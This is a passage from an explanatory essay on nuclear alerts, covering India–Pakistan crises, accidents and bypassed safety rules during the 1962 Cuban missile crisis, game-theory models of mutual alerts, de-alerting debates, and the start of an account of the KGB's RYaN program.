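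Kidwai argues that the Nasr, a battlefield nuclear weapon, makes all this less likely because it "blocked the avenues for serious military operations" by India. India has not tried a large ground invasion, but in 2025 it used cruise missiles, drones and glide bombs, which the Nasr does not help against. Tasleem argues in *How the Bomb Failed to Deliver Security in Pakistan* that the 2025 conflict exposed the limits of nuclear deterrence and turned Pakistan's attention toward conventional power.

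Air and missile strikes shorten warning further, because an attacker doesn't have to mass troops first. Pakistan had two weeks to prepare in 2025, and its authorities reportedly evacuated likely targets. But its warning was mostly political. Almost everyone expected Modi to retaliate for the Pahalgam attack, as he had after attacks in 2016 and 2019, but they didn't know when or how hard he would strike.

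### Depending on Washington

In most of these crises, each government learned about the other's intentions partly from the United States. In 2001–02 the two governments had no direct contact, and the hotline between their military operations chiefs was not in use. In 2019 India declined a call from Pakistan's prime minister to Modi. American officials could talk to both governments and had better satellites than either.

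In 2008, two days after gunmen from a Pakistan-based group began killing people in Mumbai, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan's military took extra measures to prepare for an attack, and hours passed before US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice established that the call was fake. Pakistan had already chosen Indian military targets to hit with conventional weapons as soon as India struck.

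American messages were sometimes unreliable. In December 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell assured Pakistan that India would not attack, but according to Yusuf and Zeb, India planned a major commando operation for the following month and then called it off. In 2008 Senator John McCain gave Pakistani leaders the impression that India would act and that Washington could not stop it. They responded by sending India a threat of immediate retaliation through the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs.

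Pakistan's reliance on the United States also gives it a reason to make its preparations visible to American satellites. Clary cites evidence that in some earlier crises Pakistan changed the readiness of its stockpile mainly as a signal to Washington. Such a signal can work only if the Americans care enough to step in, and India might see the same movements and respond first. On May 8, 2025, Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", but he changed course within a day.

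### Restraint or luck?

Yusuf and Zeb make the strongest case that both governments were restrained. In the five crises they studied from 2001 to 2025, they found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun to prepare nuclear weapons for use. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes the end of such crises to "mutual confidence", meaning that each side trusts the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation, because both fear nuclear war.

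Yusuf and Zeb are not neutral, since Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022. Their five cases also leave out Kargil, where the evidence of nuclear preparations is strongest. When the crucial step happens indoors, a lack of public evidence is only limited evidence that it didn't happen. But the accounts of near-disaster come mostly from American officials who took credit for preventing it.

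Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world’s likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026) warns that growing overconfidence is testing India and Pakistan's ability to manage crises. Clary gives an example of how attempts at restraint can fail. After Pakistan's first drone attack in 2025, India said it had limited its reply to the same kind of target and the same intensity. But Pakistan had denied launching any drones, so the reply looked like fresh aggression to the Pakistani public. Even Pakistanis who believed India's version might have seen strikes on Lahore and Karachi as an escalation.

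Both explanations are probably partly right. Leaders seem to have chosen not to ready nuclear weapons in 2025. General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, told Reuters soon afterwards that neither side had moved toward using them, but that nobody could rule out a miscalculation. Neither government fully controlled where every missile landed or how the other side interpreted it, and a hit on a weapons store could have made restraint much harder.

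There seems to have been no crisis on that scale since. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new rocket force to operate conventional missiles. Indian analysts should find it easier to tell conventional preparations from nuclear ones if the new force's launchers look different from nuclear launchers and operate from separate bases. If they look alike, the next crisis will bring more launchers onto the roads that could be either conventional or nuclear.

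## What accidents and losses of control come with a higher alert?

A bomb in a guarded depot is about as safe as a nuclear weapon can be. On a higher alert, people who have been working 12-hour shifts can move it onto a trailer, then an aircraft, and perhaps to an unfamiliar airfield. Commanders want this done quickly, so they waive rules and improvise. Most of the public evidence comes from October 1962, and much of that from Scott Sagan, a political scientist who searched military records for his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

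### Nuclear weapons on unfamiliar airfields

The US Air Defense Command flew interceptors, some armed with nuclear weapons for destroying Soviet bombers in the air. Around midday on October 22, 1962, hours before Kennedy's speech, it sent 161 nuclear-armed interceptors to 16 other airfields. This was the first such flight in the command's history, according to *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis* by McMullen, Volan and colleagues. Ninety-five of the aircraft had a single seat, so the pilot was alone with the weapon.

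This was one of the riskiest steps of the crisis, and it came while American forces were still at DEFCON 5. Until then, the rules had allowed such flights only at higher alert levels. In the Pacific Northwest, an air division's director of operations thought the order was a mistake and had his staff call headquarters to check. Headquarters repeated the order.

Planners had expected dispersed aircraft to stay for a few hours, but these stayed for about four weeks. Bad weather closed the main dispersal field in Wisconsin on the first day, so some aircraft went to Hulman Field in Indiana, where the runway was short and in poor condition. One F-106 landed there in a severe crosswind, its drag parachute failed, and it ran into the barrier at the end of the runway, causing minor damage.

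Keeping the aircraft armed also meant flying more weapons around. By November, interceptors in the Midwest were carrying nuclear weapons to and from their home bases every day for maintenance. In the Northwest, commanders allowed these flights only in daylight and away from towns, and had crews remove the cartridges that eject the rocket from the aircraft. One squadron commander objected that a pilot in trouble could no longer jettison the weapon. He preferred cargo planes, but using them would have meant taking the weapons apart and waiting three to five days for transport.

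The cartridges ran short because the command allowed crews to use each one only once. The division waived that rule and went back to the basic technical manual, which allowed ten uses. This was probably a small risk, but it shows that an alert can remove a safety margin within a day.

Staff also ran short, as they would for SAC's generals in 1973. Bases moved mechanics from aircraft maintenance to guard duty. One squadron had abandoned no flights on the ground in the weeks before the crisis, but abandoned 15 in the next 20 days. In Florida, where the interceptors carried only conventional weapons, 12 loaders lost their nuclear qualification for lack of practice.

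Even so, the air division covering much of the Midwest rated its safety record at the dispersal bases as excellent. Visiting inspectors found no fault with its crews' handling of weapons, and the division attributed only the Hulman accident directly to the emergency. In the Northwest, an F-102 and its pilot disappeared on a flight from a dispersal base on November 10.

### Who knew what everyone else was doing?

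SAC sent its B-47 bombers to several of the same airfields without warning the interceptor units. The arrival of eight at Duluth, Minnesota, on October 23 was "a complete surprise" to the airport. Their crews did not know that some of the runways and taxiways were hazardous or too weak for heavy aircraft.

Air defense units also lacked full information on the routes SAC's bombers would take to their targets. The two commands were changing how they shared the routes when the crisis began, and the Midwestern air defenders did not complete their records until early November. If war had come before then, crews with nuclear weapons would have had to use incomplete records to tell departing American bombers from arriving Soviet ones.

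A milder version of this problem did occur at Key West. After SAC's liaison officer left on October 23, flight plans for its reconnaissance aircraft always arrived late by teletype, so controllers kept sending fighters to identify "unknown" aircraft that turned out to be SAC's. SAC complained, and the fighter pilots received orders not to lock their radars onto its planes. A new liaison officer with a direct telephone line solved the problem.

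Before the crisis, the Air Force had scheduled a test launch of an Atlas missile at Vandenberg in California. When DEFCON 3 took effect, crews began putting nuclear warheads on the surrounding missiles but left this one with its test vehicle. They launched it over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on October 26 without further orders from Washington, according to the passage from Sagan's book in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

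Nobody stopped this launch. Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* quotes Sagan as saying that no one responsible had thought through how it might look to Soviet intelligence, which could have learned that the neighboring missiles were armed. The United States was safe partly because the Soviet Union had no satellites that could detect the launch. American officials avoided the same risk in 2022 by postponing a Minuteman test.

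The sociologist Glaeser argues that moving units from peacetime routines to crisis deployment soon left both Kennedy and Khrushchev with serious trouble controlling them, yet each thought the other was still in control. If Khrushchev had heard about the Atlas launch, he might well have assumed that Kennedy had ordered it.

### The bear at Duluth

Around midnight on October 25, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake sounded the klaxon for a Soviet attack, and pilots started the engines of their nuclear-armed interceptors. The commander telephoned Duluth, learned there was no attack, and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them, as Sagan recounts in Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear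 War*.

McMullen and colleagues place the false alarm at Duluth. In their account, pilots of the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not identify the klaxon and prepared to take off, and officers recalled them before any aircraft left the ground. The base then changed its klaxon system. The 11th had moved its dispersed aircraft to Volk Field two days earlier, so the two accounts may describe the same event or a separate event at each base. In both accounts, an ambiguous or incorrect signal sent crews to their aircraft, and someone stopped them before takeoff.

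Air defense commanders had cancelled exercises for fear that somebody would take a simulated attack for a real one. This precaution may have made the mistake more likely, because a pilot who heard the klaxon had less reason to suspect a drill.

Three days later, on the morning of October 28, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, did mistake a simulation for an attack. They reported that a missile would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, drawing on Sagan, explains that a test tape of a launch from Cuba was running when a real satellite appeared over the horizon. Other radars that should have provided a check were not operating, and the facility that normally told the operators about passing satellites had been given other work because of the crisis. NORAD officers learned that the report was false when nothing exploded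 at Tampa.

### Four keys in one room

The first Minuteman missiles were at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Their designers had required launch commands from two separate underground control centers, so that the officers in one could not fire the missiles alone. When the crisis began, the missile wing had only one working center.

General Power told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way around this. *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell, 2021) describes how airmen wired the essential part of a second control unit into the existing center, so that two crews could turn four keys together there. A launch still took four people, but all four could now be in one place.

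The Air Force had accepted the missiles before contractors finished testing them, and the maintenance crew had never seen a live nuclear warhead. A weapons specialist at the base recalled that 16-hour days were normal, including weekends. SAC asked for an urgent study of whether a missile could launch by accident. The system passed, but crews still closed the silo lids, disconnected the explosive charges that opened them, and locked the lids by hand. A missile that ignited by accident would have blown up in its silo. To fire one deliberately, a team would have had to reconnect the charges and escape by truck.

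The first missile went on alert on October 27, though *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (2016) describes its condition as closer to "emergency combat status than true alert". Burr reports that contractors had to stay at the sites to keep the missiles working. Andrus later admitted he had been nervous, because being 99 percent sure that a missile would not launch by accident was not good enough.

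In Sagan's harsher account, as Connor reported it, officers had given themselves the ability to launch without authorization, and someone altered the evidence before investigators arrived. Hallsell's account makes it less likely that rogue officers were to blame, since Power himself had asked for a workaround. The disconnected lids would also have hindered an unauthorized launch. But the wing still defeated a safeguard against such a launch, and it wasn't the only unit to bypass safety rules. Air Force Global Strike Command, which now runs the missiles, acknowledges that special orders bypassed some safety regulations that month to make missiles usable. If someone did alter the evidence, that was also serious, because it could have kept investigators from discovering the practice and correcting it.

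### Why did airborne alert end?

Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In a 1959 trial, one wing kept five B-52s aloft at all times for four months. SAC had flown more than 6,000 such missions by 1961, according to its *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991). On January 18, 1961, it finally got permission to announce the flights, provided it called them "training".

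Six days later a B-52 lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, five of the six safety devices on one of the bombs failed.

On January 17, 1966, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refueling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over farmland. Another fell into the sea, and the US Navy took nearly three months to recover it. On January 21, 1968, the crew of another B-52 bailed out after a fire in the cabin, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. The explosives in all four of its bombs went off, contaminating the area.

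The crash settled a long-running argument over airborne alert, and the United States ended the flights the next day. McNamara had wanted to cancel them in 1966 because missiles in silos and submarines could by then survive a surprise attack. SAC objected, and they compromised on four bombers a day. The accidents had also become a diplomatic problem, particularly with Denmark, which governed Greenland and did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory.

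The ban did not last through the next alert. In October 1969, 21 months after the Thule crash, Nixon's secret alert put nuclear-armed B-52s back in the air over Alaska.

The Soviet Union avoided this type of accident because its bombers seem never to have patrolled with nuclear weapons. But its alerts required people to move and load bombs at the most dangerous time.

### Do complex systems always fail?

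Sagan used these episodes to test two theories about dangerous technology. One was normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow thought serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in. Adding a safety device may not help, because it also adds complexity.

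High reliability theory is more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do hazardous work with very few accidents. They credited leaders who put safety first, constant training, backups for critical parts, and freedom for people on the spot to act.

Sagan expected nuclear forces to be a hard case for Perrow's normal accident theory, because no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. He nevertheless concluded that it explained his findings better than the competing theory did. In Duluth, Minnesota, an animal on a fence set off an alarm that brought nuclear-armed aircraft close to takeoff, which the alarm's designers had surely never imagined.

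Backup circuits also failed together. On November 24, 1961, SAC lost contact with both the Thule warning radar and NORAD. Two separate breakdowns seemed so unlikely that SAC ordered its entire alert force to prepare for takeoff. A single failed telephone switch in Colorado had cut both connections, because the telephone company had not provided the separate circuits it had promised. SAC cancelled the order after a B-52 circling over Thule made contact with the radar station.

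In that case, airborne alert helped correct a false alarm. But Sagan pointed out that a bomber on the same duty could have crashed into the station and knocked out both the radar and the aircraft SAC relied on to check it. If a bomb had also gone off, the result would have looked very much like the start of an attack.

High reliability theorists can point to the people who prevented disaster. The commander at Volk Field telephoned before letting anyone take off, and in the 1970s almost every Soviet command center that received a false alert order ignored it. Near misses alone can't settle the argument, because a supporter of Perrow would count the failures in these cases and a supporter of La Porte would count the recoveries.

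An alert can weaken several safeguards at the same time, as it did in 1962, when the crisis took away the satellite notices at Moorestown and made every false alarm more believable. High reliability also depends on practiced routines, and an alert replaces many of them with improvised ones. The evidence from aircraft carriers therefore probably applies better to forces on day-to-day alert than to forces going through a sudden generation.

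Low readiness also carries risks, which is an argument for regular practice. In August 2007, long after American bombers had come off alert, a crew at Minot mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52. For 36 hours nobody in the Air Force noticed that the warheads were missing.

### What can a clean record show?

No alert has caused a nuclear detonation. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) cites a declassified document that lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which wants missiles taken off high alert, accepts that the record suggests safety measures work well enough to make a detonation unlikely.

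How unlikely a detonation appears depends on how many chances there were for one. If each event has a probability p of causing a detonation, the chance of getting through n independent events without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this to the 32 accidents and to five American alerts (1960, 1962, 1969, 1973 and 2001).

| Assumed risk of detonation per event | Chance of none in 5 alerts | Chance of none in 32 accidents |
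|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 72% |
| 1 in 20 | 77% | 19% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 3% |

The accident record makes a detonation risk as high as 1 in 10 per accident very hard to believe, but it is consistent with 1 in 100. The five alerts are much weaker evidence. Even if each had carried a 1 in 10 risk, the United States would more likely than not have got through all five without a detonation. The calculation treats events as equally dangerous, but the 1962 alert involved far more weapons than the one in 1960. It also leaves out the danger that a false alarm or a misread launch could start a deliberate war.

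### Which safety devices changed the risk?

In the 1960s the United States began fitting some weapons with permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. These locks protect against theft and unauthorized use more than against fires and crashes.

From the late 1970s, American designers protected new warheads against accidents with "strong links" and "weak links". A strong link is a switch that keeps electricity from the detonators unless it receives a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part the warhead needs in order to detonate, and it is designed to fail in a fire before the heat can damage the strong link. The design goal was a detonation risk of no more than one in a million per accident. At that rate, the chance of no detonation in 32 accidents would be 99.997 percent, though engineers have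 to estimate such small risks from tests and models.

Some newer warheads also contain insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by fire or impact. It would probably have prevented most of the plutonium contamination at Palomares and Thule. Several American warheads still lack it, including those on submarines.

Minuteman crews now have a better safeguard than the one at Malmstrom in 1962. If a single crew tries to launch, the missiles do not launch for at least 30 minutes, and any other surviving crew in the squadron can cancel the order. Blair notes that a later modification stopped crews from setting this timer themselves. The safeguard still depends on working communications. In October 2010, a badly installed circuit card cut off contact with 50 missiles in Wyoming for nearly an hour. Blair warned that crews could not have detected or cancelled an unauthorized launch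 during that time.

None of these devices would have helped the pilots at Volk Field work out whether the klaxon was real, or stopped the Atlas test. Ending day-to-day bomber alert in 1991 probably did the most to reduce the risk of bomber accidents, though putting the whole bomber force back on alert would bring back much of that risk.

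## Does raising the alert narrow leaders' later choices?

Raising the alert can leave leaders with more choices or fewer, although in principle they lose none because they can cancel it. Much depends on whether the alert makes their weapons harder to destroy or only quicker to fire.

Raising the alert can give leaders more time to decide. If bombers are sitting on a few runways and submarines are in port, a president who hears that missiles are on the way may have to launch the weapons that are ready before they are destroyed. Once the bombers have dispersed and the submarines are at sea, the president can wait to find out whether the report is true. In 1960 the economist Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, called for forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at a false alarm. The adversary benefits too, because it has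 less reason to fear a hasty launch.

But an alert can also give leaders a reason to use their forces soon, before their readiness runs out. Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) quotes, gives the example of bombers that take off on warning and then come home. They are short of fuel, their crews are tired and some of the planes need repairs, so for a while the force is less ready than if it had stayed on the ground. Early missiles had a similar problem, since they could not stay fueled for long.

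Standing down can be awkward as well. The side that goes first is briefly weaker, and its rival may conclude that it is exhausted.

### Can fear alone start a war?

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. He compared them to an armed homeowner and an armed burglar who meet downstairs at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

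In Schelling's first model, the chance of attack depends on a threshold rather than rising a little with each round of "he thinks I think." The book version (Schelling, 1980) gives each side a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. It scores peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. If both chances are below 50 percent, neither side chooses to attack, however much each worries about the other's worries, but if either chance is above 50 percent, both sides attack.

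He did find a spiral when he added imperfect warning systems. Operators have to choose how much evidence they need before they treat a report as an attack. If they require less, they will miss fewer real attacks but react to more false alarms. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly require less evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival has reason to require less evidence too, which worries the first government even more.

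Both governments behave rationally in this model, yet they end up in more danger than if they had left their standards of evidence unchanged. Schelling found that two identical rivals could do best with no warning systems, if each preferred peace to a successful surprise attack. A less drastic agreement would be hard to enforce, because neither rival can see how much evidence the other would require in an emergency.

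Raising an alert is a much smaller step than attacking, but it can in effect lower the standard of evidence for concluding that an enemy attack has begun, because crews who expect one are easier to convince.

### A game with two alerts

A simpler game applies the same reasoning to alerts. Two rivals in a crisis each decide whether to raise the alert or hold, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

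| Your choice | Other side holds | Other side alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | 0 |
| Alert | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the other side raises its alert, the average payoffs are:

Hold: 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p

Alert: 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

Holding is better only if 4 − 4p is greater than 3 − p, which means p must be below one third. A government that puts p at 30 percent should hold, but at 35 percent it should raise the alert, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

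The threshold comes from comparing two mistakes. A needless alert lowers the payoff by one point (from 4 to 3), while failing to match the other side's alert lowers it by two (from 2 to 0). Schelling's general formula compares the odds that the other side will act with the ratio of these losses, and it also gives a threshold of one third.

If both sides hold, neither has a reason to change. But the same is true if both are on alert, because a government that stood down alone would go from 2 to 0. They would have to stand down together, or each would need some assurance that the other would follow.

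A government that holds while its rival alerts gets a payoff of 0, on the assumption that it would be in serious trouble. Changing only that payoff shows how much survivable forces matter.

| Payoff for holding while the other side alerts | Hold if the chance of the other side alerting is below |
|---|---|
| −2 (forces very vulnerable) | 20% |
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 (forces safe without an alert) | 100% |

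A government whose forces are safe day to day can watch its rival's alert and do nothing, but one that must disperse its forces to protect them has to react to much weaker evidence.

The game leaves out the fact that each side watches the other. If both could see an alert immediately and match it in time, both should hold, since whoever moved first would end up with 2 instead of 4. The temptation to go first depends on the other side noticing late or catching up slowly. Real alerts also come in degrees, and leaders can talk to each other, misjudge each other's aims, or raise the alert just to send a message. The game also leaves out accidents and assumes that governments control their own forces.

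### Could leaders lose control?

Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, doubted that leaders would stay in control after raising the alert. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, written late in the Cold War, he argued that American and Soviet forces had become parts of a single system, because each side's sensors picked up the other's precautions almost immediately, and each precaution could lead to another. He compared this to 1914, when mobilization orders could move Europe toward war but not back from it.

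Bracken accepted that the system coped well in peacetime. NORAD and other commands dealt safely with some 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982. But he worried that several alarms might arrive together in a crisis, after an alert had removed some of the usual checks.

On the night of November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. According to Bracken, the timing made the reports look connected.

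Bracken's example of the two forces interacting is less alarming. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed some aircraft. The submarines soon moved away, so this limited alert led to a retreat rather than a counter-alert. Bracken thought the same steps would look much more threatening at a higher level of alert. That is plausible, but he gave no nuclear case in which they had set off a spiral.

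The comparison with 1914 also has limits. Schelling pointed out that railways and land borders gave an advantage to whichever army reached the frontier first. If the great powers had all been islands, the defender would have had the advantage and waiting would have been safer. Countries with missile submarines at sea are in some ways more like Schelling's islands.

Lebow (1988), in *Nuclear Crisis Management*, distinguished three causes of the First World War: pre-emption, loss of control and miscalculated escalation. He thought all three were equally serious threats in the nuclear age. Survivable weapons mainly reduce the risk of pre-emption. They do less to stop a commander from exceeding orders or a leader from misjudging how far the other side can be pushed.

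Bruce Blair thought the people and communications that control the weapons were more vulnerable than the weapons. According to Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Blair believed that a president who waited out an attack might be unable to organize the planned retaliation. That risk would create strong pressure to launch on warning, whatever the official policy. Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007) quotes him calling the result "going to war by checklist".

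A Carnegie Endowment chapter comparing nuclear and cyber conflict gives the same fear, along with short warning times, as a reason for predelegation. Predelegation reduces the pressure on a president to decide at once, but only by letting someone else decide. Schelling noted that a person with delegated authority may not make the decision a president would have reached after consulting others. An alert that gets leaders and command posts out of danger therefore protects leaders' choices better than one that only readies more missiles.

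### The re-alerting race

Some of these critics wanted to "de-alert" missiles in peacetime too, making them slower to launch so that nobody could fire them in response to a false alarm. One way to do this is to store the warheads away from the missiles. Blair (1997) cited the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as an example of the danger. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the right people.

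Opponents reply that in a crisis both sides would rush to put the warheads back. The side that finished first could destroy the other's weapons before they were ready. The Obama administration worried about this in 2010.

Ford, a former State Department official, observes that advocates of de-alerting worry about the minutes after tactical warning, while opponents worry about the days or weeks of strategic warning before it, when governments with unready forces might feel compelled to take alarming steps early. Opponents also argue that if inspectors could detect re-alerting quickly, their reports might start a race to re-alert, but that without good inspections each side would be tempted to keep some weapons ready in secret.

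The game suggests that quick detection could also help, because a government has less to gain from a head start if its rival will notice and catch up.

*Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a hypothetical race between Red and Blue. Each has ten off-alert missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile. In a crisis, both hurry to get their missiles ready. Blue finishes first and fires two missiles, enough to aim two warheads at each of Red's silos, and has 80 warheads left.

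If Blue has a 95 percent chance of destroying each missile, the chance of destroying all ten is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Red has a 40 percent chance of keeping at least one missile, which could hit ten of Blue's cities. Kristensen and McKinzie conclude that attacking would be an unacceptable risk, even in a race designed to reward the winner.

The calculation assumes that each silo survives or is destroyed independently of the others. If a single factor, such as a flaw in Blue's guidance system, determined the outcome for all ten, the chance that any missile survived would be only 5 percent.

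A bigger problem is that Blue might not expect peace if it waited. If Blue was certain that Red was about to attack, striking first with a 40 percent chance of losing ten cities might look better than letting Red go first, though it would be foolish if Blue thought the crisis would pass. According to The New York Review of Books, Betts doubted that a group of leaders would ever calmly agree that nuclear war was certain. His doubt is the best reason to think the race would stop short of war, but it depends on leaders staying calm.

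Kristensen and McKinzie also looked at the actual forces of 2012. They estimated that if all of these were off alert and one side attacked by surprise, about 88 American or 37 Russian warheads in silos would survive. Using a Pentagon computer model, they calculated that 37 warheads of 300 kilotons each could cause more than 115 million casualties in American cities. Leaders would have to be desperate to launch a surprise attack at that risk.

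### Should some forces stay ready?

Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man" because the United States and Russia already plan to put more forces on alert in a crisis. A race could happen today, as they say, but Russia would gain little by finishing its preparations a few hours earlier, because roughly half of America's deployed strategic warheads are ready day to day. A head start could matter more if both sides began with nothing ready.

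The main argument for keeping some forces on alert is that leaders who always have some weapons ready feel less need to change the alert level in a crisis, except as a deliberate signal. Ford notes that even Blair, the best-known advocate of de-alerting, conceded part of this argument. Blair wrote that de-alerted forces could be prone to "breakneck re-alerting", and that forces already on alert could provide "ballast" while others got ready.

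In War on the Rocks' *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, Mel Deaile and Al Mauroni of the US Air Force say an enemy would need more than 500 weapons to destroy America's silos and launch centers. They say that if the missiles were off alert and submarine warheads were in storage, a few weapons could destroy the bomber and submarine bases and leave the country in jeopardy. However, an enemy would still have to attack the silos unless the Air Force had moved the missiles' warheads elsewhere.

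Former officials disagree about whether ready missiles give a president more time. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, told Congress in 2012 that land-based missiles allow the most time to consider options because they can be used so quickly. A group that included General James Cartwright, who had commanded US nuclear forces, said such missiles severely limit a president's deliberation. It said warning crews may have three minutes to judge an alarm, and the president at most twelve to decide. Payne's argument makes sense early in a crisis, when ready missiles let a president put off an alert, but the group's is stronger once an attack seems to be under way.

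Kristensen and McKinzie's best argument relies on the fact that a weapon can be safe from attack without being quick to fire. An enemy cannot easily destroy a submarine hidden at sea, even if its crew needs days to prepare a launch. Britain has operated roughly this way since 1998, with one submarine always on patrol and, by the government's account, normally at several days' notice to fire. Britain's 1998 defence review rejected keeping the submarines in port, because sending one to sea during a crisis might escalate it.

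Other de-alerting has gone smoothly. During the Cold War, NATO's nuclear-capable fighters in Europe could be ready in minutes. After 1995 they needed weeks, and after 2002 they needed months. Ford objects that the big reductions of 1991 mostly involved weapons that nobody needed any more, while enough missiles stayed on alert to make the change safe. This is a fair objection to treating those reductions as a precedent for taking everything off alert, but not to taking more weapons off alert in stages. Kristensen and McKinzie proposed starting with two thirds of the American silo missiles and one aging Russian type, which would still have left each side with at least 660 warheads on alert.

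They also argued that a race lasting three months would be much safer than one lasting three hours. This is probably true, provided that leaders use the time to talk.

### Has one alert ever set off another?

If alerts worked like a ratchet, rivals should usually have matched each other's. In the main cases they mostly did not.

| Alert | Did the rival raise nuclear readiness? |
|---|---|
| United States, 1960 | Not as far as anyone knows |
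| United States, 1962 | Yes, though apparently only partly |
| United States, 1969 | Not as far as anyone knows |
| United States, 1973 | No; Brezhnev refused to mobilize |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | No |
| India and Pakistan, 1999 | Possibly both, but the evidence is disputed |
| Russia, 2022 | No |

The clearest case of a mutual alert is the Cuban missile crisis, when American and Soviet forces were on alert for almost the same 30 days, according to Barrett. The Soviet alert against China in 1969 may be another, since China put its own forces on alert that October. Moscow may have meant its alert mostly to put pressure on China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to a September 1969 article by a Soviet writer with KGB connections, who said that Soviet weapons were aimed at Chinese nuclear sites but that he saw no "noticeable preparations for war" in Moscow.

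All of these alerts ended without nuclear war. In 1962 the strain of staying ready led air force commanders in Europe to ask for a lower alert, not an attack. India and Pakistan, which store most of their warheads separately, are the nearest example of two de-alerted rivals. They have had several crises since 2001 without any publicly confirmed race to get weapons ready.

One explanation is that leaders understand the danger and hold back. Schelling suggested that the Soviet Union may have deliberately avoided drastic alert measures in 1962. He also thought that some instability could make people more careful, as people are more careful in a canoe than in a rowboat.

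But the sample is small and not random. Leaders are more likely to order an alert when they expect the other side to tolerate it. In 1983 Perroots advised against one, so nobody found out how Soviet forces would have reacted. The Soviet Union also had fewer ways to match an American bomber alert because, as Podvig explains, it did not keep its own bombers armed and ready. Some alerts may still be secret, and Leitenberg lists an alleged, unannounced Israeli one in 1973. If a mutual alert had led to a large nuclear war, few historians might have survived to record it.

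Even if 1962, 1969 and 1999 all count as mutual alerts, three peaceful endings are little proof that such alerts are safe. If each had carried a one in five risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all three would still have been 51 percent. The record is decent evidence that one alert does not automatically produce another. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if two countries both reached their highest level of readiness, because that may never have happened.

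No wargame or statistical study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested whether raising the alert narrows leaders' later choices. The closest recent work is a chronology of nuclear signals during the war in Ukraine. Horovitz and Smetana (2026) published the data in *Russia’s Nuclear Signaling in the War Against Ukraine*. The accompanying paper, in Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025), follows statements and visible military actions by Russia, the United States and NATO allies from autumn 2021 to January 2025. Researchers can use it to see the order of these moves, but it covers only one war, which included no mutual alert.

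## What happened when the KGB put its warning signs into a computer?

In 1983, Perroots and his analysts used their own judgment to assess the warning signs. By then, the KGB had spent several years trying to give part of that work to computers. Its program was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Some sources call it VRYAN, where the V stands for "surprise".

RYaN was the name of both a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power and a worldwide effort by officers from the KGB and allied services to watch the United States and its allies for signs of a coming attack. Many accounts treat the two as one, which makes RYaN sound more like a working alarm than it probably was.

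### A score for national power

The 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gives the fullest public account of the KGB's computer model. In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without such a model. The Politburo approved one, and it went into use in 1979.

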